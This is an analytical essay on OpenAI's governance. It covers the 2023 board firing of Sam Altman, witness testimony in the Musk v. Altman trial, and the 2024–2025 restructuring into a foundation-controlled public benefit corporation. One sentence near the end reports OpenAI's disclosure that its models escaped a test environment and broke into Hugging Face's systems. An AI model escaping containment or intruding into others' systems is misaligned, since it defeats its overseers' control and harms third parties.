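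The ChatGPT example is the best known and probably the weakest. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* pointed out that the underlying model had been available to developers since March 2022, and that OpenAI's staff expected little from the chatbot. The highest guess in a betting pool on its first-week users was 100,000. Altman may simply not have thought the launch important enough to mention. However, Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without any communication to the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Musk is the plaintiff, and Zilis works for his company Neuralink and has four children with him, so her evidence also needs some caution. The Startup Fund and the safety processes are more serious examples, because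 a board needs accurate information about both to do its job.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that the directors also had about 70 pages of internal messages and other material, which Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request. The dossier accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying to executives and directors, including about safety. Both reporters see the firing as a key to understanding Altman's leadership, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

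Sutskever confirmed much of this under oath the next month. He said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board and had considered removing Altman for at least that long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had earlier said his document was 52 pages long, so The New Yorker's figure may include other people's material. Sutskever runs a competing company, which gives him a motive to damage OpenAI, but he also testified that he owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7bn.

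Other witnesses described similar conduct. Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", with no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley testified to "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behaviour and to a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). These accounts closely match that of the FT's source, who said in November 2023 that there was "no one big problem".

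The four observations are not independent, however, because Sutskever and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", and Toner and McCauley relied partly on what executives told them.

Altman rejects the accusation. The Mendocino Voice reported that when Musk's lawyer listed the four witnesses who had said under oath that Altman lied to or misled people, Altman replied that he was not aware of their statements but disagreed with them. He attributed the trouble with the board to "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether Altman had been honest.

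OpenAI's main defence is the WilmerHale review, for which the lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents. In its summary, OpenAI wrote that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". News reports overstated this finding when they treated it as clearing him, because very little conduct would *oblige* a board to fire a chief executive. The published findings do not answer the harder question of whether Altman's conduct gave the directors good reason to fire him.

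Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had overseen the review, later wrote in The Economist that they found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Their account is evidence of his openness, but only toward a new board just after the old one had fired him for not being candid.

David Schizer, an expert on non-profits whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission and should not accept incomplete or unreliable information. His opinion relied on facts that the lawyers asked him to assume. Still, few people would dispute the principle, and it sets a much lower bar than "mandate". The directors had a reasonable case for firing Altman by that standard, though this judgment is tentative for anyone who has not seen the documents.

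### Did they handle the firing badly?

Gerut (2024) reports in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that WilmerHale found the directors had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Gerut also reports that they failed to foresee that firing him would destabilise the company. This is much stronger evidence for Evans's remark about power than anything in Evans's own column.

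The board's failure to explain its decision is harder to excuse because Sutskever had spent a year preparing. The directors had a long document ready but published only one sentence about candour. Sutskever testified that he avoided the internet for most of the following weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's staff. Murati, the directors' choice for interim chief executive, had her own complaints about Altman, yet even she had to press them for a fuller justification. If the directors could not satisfy her, they were unlikely to persuade 700 employees who had never dealt with the board.

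Toner has defended the secrecy. In remarks that The Verge reported, she said the directors believed that if Altman had "any inkling" of their plans, he would "pull out all the stops" to undermine them before they could vote. Later events partly support that fear. McCauley testified that the directors heard after the firing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". But that fear justifies secrecy only until the vote. Once Altman knew, silence protected nobody except perhaps the directors, who faced threats of legal action.

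The directors did have one fallback. Sutskever confirmed that after the firing they met Anthropic to discuss a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, which shows that the contact reported in 2023 was serious. He was "not excited" by the idea, and OpenAI's employees seem very unlikely to have welcomed it, since many were already threatening to leave.

Before WilmerHale reported, Moore argued in her Lex newsletter that OpenAI should publish the inquiry's conclusions, "if only in outline". She acknowledged that the law did not require this, and that even listed companies need not give the reasons for a chief executive's exit, but she argued that OpenAI's products made its leadership a matter of public concern. OpenAI met her request in a narrow sense by publishing a summary of the findings with almost none of the evidence behind them. The New Yorker reported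 that OpenAI never released a written report, which many employees and executives had expected. Altman recalled that the new directors received oral briefings, though a person involved disputed this.

### Could any such board have won?

Altman's own comments support Ord's view that the real power lay outside the board. He said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure", according to California Insider. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer at the trial, he added that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. That is legally correct, but the directors were using their legal power to undo their own decision, which shows how little it was worth by then.

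The trial also showed why some people backed Altman's return. Sutskever said he signed the staff letter to try to save the company from destruction. Murati wanted Altman to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she supported his return because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. None of these reasons depended on trusting Altman, and Microsoft's offer to hire everyone gave even employees who shared the directors' worries a reason to oppose the board.

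A board of outsiders also relies on the person it supervises for much of its information. McCauley had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist pressure from investors, but she testified that it needed OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed. Capping investors' returns and denying them votes did not ensure that the leaders would do so.

This does not prove that no such board could have prevailed. These directors made avoidable mistakes. A board that had made its case publicly, secured Murati's firm support and planned how to keep the staff might have succeeded, though it would still have depended on Microsoft's computers.

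The FT's feature compared OpenAI with Anthropic and DeepMind. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2020 over its commitment to safety, took minority investments from Google and Amazon but let an independent trust appoint some of its directors. DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google and then fought for more independence. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI research, although Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind founder, ran the combined unit. DeepMind's case suggests that independence is hard to win from an owner after a sale. Anthropic's trust had more formal power, but in 2023 nobody had tested it by trying to remove a popular chief executive against the wishes of staff and investors.

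The defeat affected safety work at OpenAI, whatever the directors' motives had been. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Campbell could have moved to another job at the company, but she left because she saw none that would let her continue the work.

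## FT reporting on OpenAI's restructuring

When Altman returned in November 2023, a non-profit board still controlled OpenAI, with new members but the same legal powers. A year later OpenAI proposed to end that control. The FT reported on the proposal, OpenAI's retreat from it and the October 2025 compromise. Readers can now check much of that reporting against official documents.

### The 2024 plan

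On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it planned to turn its capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), which would run the whole business. The non-profit would no longer control the company but would continue as a charity in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it planned the change because investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at the scale of funding it now needed, as Hays reported in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company* (2024).

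Conventional equity means ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Some investors had already written this demand into a contract. When OpenAI raised $6.6bn in October 2024, it promised to become a PBC within two years, and the investors could claw back their money if it did not, according to the Financial Times' *Elon Musk wants courts to force OpenAI to auction off* (2025).

The demand for ordinary shares does not explain why the non-profit had to lose control, because a company can issue them and still let one holder choose its directors. OpenAI ended up doing roughly this.

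The plan also raised the question of what the non-profit should get for giving up control of one of the world's most valuable private companies and its right to all profits above the caps. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that includes a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, cites a January 2025 FT story that put the proposed stake at about $30bn. The same month, Elon Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, sent the attorneys-general of California and Delaware a letter, seen by the FT, asking them to make OpenAI auction a large stake. Toberoff said he was writing for AI investors who wanted to bid. A person with knowledge of OpenAI's thinking replied that Musk's camp simply "want more chaos", the FT reported in another edition of the story, *Musk calls on California and Delaware to force auction of OpenAI stake*.

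### Musk's bid and special voting rights

In February 2025, a group of investors led by Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and now ran a rival, xAI, offered $97.4bn for the non-profit's assets. OpenAI's board rejected the offer within days. Nolan explained in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (2025) that the directors had a duty only to the mission and did not have to take the best price. But the bid made a low valuation harder to defend, and Altman had reportedly suggested paying the non-profit around half as much.

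A few days after the rejection, the FT reported that Altman and the board were considering special voting rights for the non-profit. It cited people with direct knowledge of the discussions and said OpenAI had made no firm decision. The rights would let the non-profit's directors overrule big investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank, according to Misra's summary for Reuters, *OpenAI weighs special voting rights to guard against hostile takeovers, FT reports*.

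Shares usually carry one vote each, so whoever buys most of them can choose the directors, and through them the chief executive. Special voting rights can prevent this. A company can create a separate class of shares with extra votes, or with the sole right to appoint directors, and give it to one holder. Other investors can then own most of the company without controlling it. Fortune (2025) compared the idea to Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta.

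The FT also pointed out that such rights could address Musk's complaint that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Whether they would depends on who holds them. The paper noted that companies commonly use these rights to "entrench the power of founders", and a non-profit board friendly to Altman could use them to protect either him or the mission from shareholders.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. The FT opened its report, which The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI ditches plan to convert to for-profit business*, by saying that OpenAI was abandoning plans to turn itself into a for-profit company. This overstated the change. OpenAI's business was already in a for-profit subsidiary, which would still become a public benefit corporation. Investors and employees would still get ordinary shares, and the profit caps would still go. Altman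 wrote to staff that the caps "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many strong competitors. As the FT explained further down, OpenAI dropped only the part of the plan that removed the non-profit's control.

Investors kept their leverage because, the FT reported, both recent funding rounds, one of $6.6bn and one of $40bn led by SoftBank, depended on the conversion. OpenAI risked losing $10bn of SoftBank's money if it missed the year-end deadline. The FT also wrote that "any delay or derailment" would let investors claw back cash, but this was inaccurate for the $6.6bn round, since the paper had reported in January that OpenAI had two years to convert. A person close to OpenAI told the FT that the company was confident of finishing in time. OpenAI evidently did not expect investors to walk away over the non-profit's control, provided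 they got their shares.

Under Delaware law, the attorney-general represents the beneficiaries of a non-profit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney-general supervises charitable assets held in the state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The FT reported that both officials wanted assurances that OpenAI would keep to its charitable purposes and value the non-profit's assets fairly.

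Musk had less legal standing. In March 2025 the judge in his lawsuit, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, rejected his argument that OpenAI's directors had a financial interest in the conversion. Fortune (2025) reported that she ruled neither Musk nor his fellow plaintiff Shivon Zilis could bring that complaint, because neither was still involved in OpenAI.

### Did Musk cause the reversal?

The FT wrote in its opening sentence that the decision came "after intense criticism from Elon Musk", and The Irish Times referred to his "pressure campaign" in its subheading. Neither quite claimed that Musk caused the decision, but most readers would conclude that he did. Altman denied that outside pressure was the reason and told reporters, "You're all obsessed with Elon." Toberoff said the announcement "changes nothing", because charitable assets would still go to private persons, including Altman and Microsoft.

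The documents suggest that the attorneys-general influenced the decision. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys-general's offices, which fits poorly with Altman's denial of outside pressure. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) more directly attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney-general, and her Californian colleague Rob Bonta. Jennings had an interest in taking credit, and OpenAI had an interest in denying it to Musk, but their accounts agree that both attorneys-general's offices were involved.

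Musk may still have had some influence. His letter and bid drew attention to the price of the non-profit's assets, one of the questions the attorneys-general were examining. But Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, before the letter or the bid, and Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit. Non-profits, labour leaders and foundations had also petitioned Bonta in April, and OpenAI answered their petition at length after the reversal, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The FT mentioned former employees and academics among the opponents, but gave Musk far more space.

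### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received 26 per cent of the shares, then worth about $130bn. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135bn, and employees and other investors held 47 per cent. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's share would have been 32.5 per cent without the recent funding rounds. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services.

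The Foundation's $130bn stake was worth more than four times the figure reported in January and more than Musk's bid, though OpenAI's valuation had risen sharply in the meantime. The stake is harder to compare with what the non-profit gave up. Under the old structure, if OpenAI had made $1tn in profits above the caps, the non-profit would have received all of it. A 26 per cent shareholder has a claim to $260bn of it. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares, which pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange was fair because neither the number of shares nor the old caps are fully public. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favouring speed.

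The attorneys-general attached conditions, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out in detail:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
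- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and within a year at least one more director must do the same.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that can vote on directors.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a reduction in its own rights.

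On matters other than safety and security, the company's directors can weigh the mission against profit. That is a real loss compared with 2023, when the mission came first in every decision. *Not For Private Gain* gives lobbying as an example of a decision where the mission and profit might conflict.

### Can the Foundation still fire the chief executive?

The Foundation holds special "Class N" shares, which give its board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. OpenAI says the Foundation can replace directors "at any time". These shares are a form of special voting rights, so the FT's February story was right about the direction OpenAI was taking.

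Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate of incorporation that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation objects, removal at the October 2025 holdings would require nine-tenths of the other shares, which is impossible without Microsoft.

In 2023 the non-profit's board could fire Altman itself. That decision now belongs to the company's board and requires the votes of two-thirds of the directors who are not employees, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter, is a weak source, but it was reporting on court documents prepared by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness. With six such directors in October 2025, the threshold was four votes, the same number as in 2023. OpenAI added two outside directors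 in July 2026, and if nobody left, the threshold rose to six out of eight.

The Foundation's board could get around this by replacing the company's directors with people willing to fire Altman. But in October 2025 seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so most of them would have to remove themselves from it first. If they wanted to fire Altman, they could vote to do so as company directors. The Foundation's separate power would matter only if its board disagreed with the company's, which is very unlikely while the same people sit on both.

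Legally, the Foundation has kept an indirect version of the 2023 board's power. But it is no better protected against the threat that defeated that board, which was that the staff would leave for Microsoft. Employees and investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns, so they have even more to lose from a sudden firing.

### Is the Foundation's control real?

In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". He argued that the company's success would now directly fund the Foundation, which planned to commit $25bn to curing diseases and protecting society against AI risks. He also acknowledged that OpenAI had made several changes because of the attorneys-general and that the changes had made it better.

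Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Altman's firing is an obvious counterexample, although he was reinstated five days later, which arguably supports Weissman's case. Not For Private Gain considered the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan, mainly because of the safety committee's powers.

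There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information, according to a review of OpenAI's compliance by Not For Private Gain (2026). He said the company had not pushed back. The testimony does not establish how long the delays were or what they cost OpenAI, so it is hard to know whether the committee has ever overruled a strong commercial interest.

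The same review gave reasons for doubt. By September 2026, the Foundation had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing the company. OpenAI had until late October to name the second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board, and had not yet done so. Taylor had testified that the company "ensures safety", while the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization". In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The committee was to oversee OpenAI's investigation, but the public record does not show whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

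### The verdict and a share listing

In April 2026, Musk asked the court to unwind the restructuring and remove Altman and Greg Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). On 18 May 2026, the jury found for OpenAI because the statute of limitations had run out. The verdict left the new structure in place, but the jury did not find that OpenAI had kept its promises to the charity.

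It also removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI, by then valued at $852bn, remained on track for one of the largest listings in history. A listing would not in itself end the Foundation's control, because new shareholders would not get Class N shares. But the Foundation's board can choose to give those shares up, and most of the directors who would make that decision also run the company, for which the shares might be inconvenient.

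California would get notice of a change to the Foundation's rights, but the agreement gives it no explicit veto. The attorneys-general would probably have to go to court to stop such a change. Two days after the restructuring, the FT reported that Jennings's office had warned of legal action if OpenAI failed to act in the public interest. Jennings described her office as "not shy to go into the courtroom".

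### The FT's licensing deal with OpenAI

The FT had a business relationship with OpenAI throughout this period. On 29 April 2024 the two announced a deal that lets ChatGPT show summaries and quotations from FT articles, with links. They also agreed to develop AI products for FT readers, and the FT had already bought ChatGPT access for all its employees, according to OpenAI's *We're bringing the Financial Times' world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024). Nieman Lab reported in *The Financial Times inks new licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024) that OpenAI can train its models on the FT's archive, including paywalled articles. Neither company disclosed the price, but John Ridding, the FT Group's chief executive, said it was right that AI platforms pay publishers.

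The deal came five months after the board crisis, so the FT's November 2023 reports predate it. The FT covered the restructuring after the deal, and readers of that coverage have good reason to want to know about the payments. The Irish Times' copy of the May 2025 story does not mention them, but the FT may still have disclosed them to its own readers, since a newspaper that reprints an article under licence may leave out a note that appeared with the original.

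There is no evidence that the deal influenced the reporting. The May 2025 story prominently featured OpenAI's most hostile critic and quoted his lawyer's accusation that charitable assets were going to Altman and Microsoft. Other newspapers have had the opposite financial interest. The New York Times, for example, was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement while it covered the restructuring.
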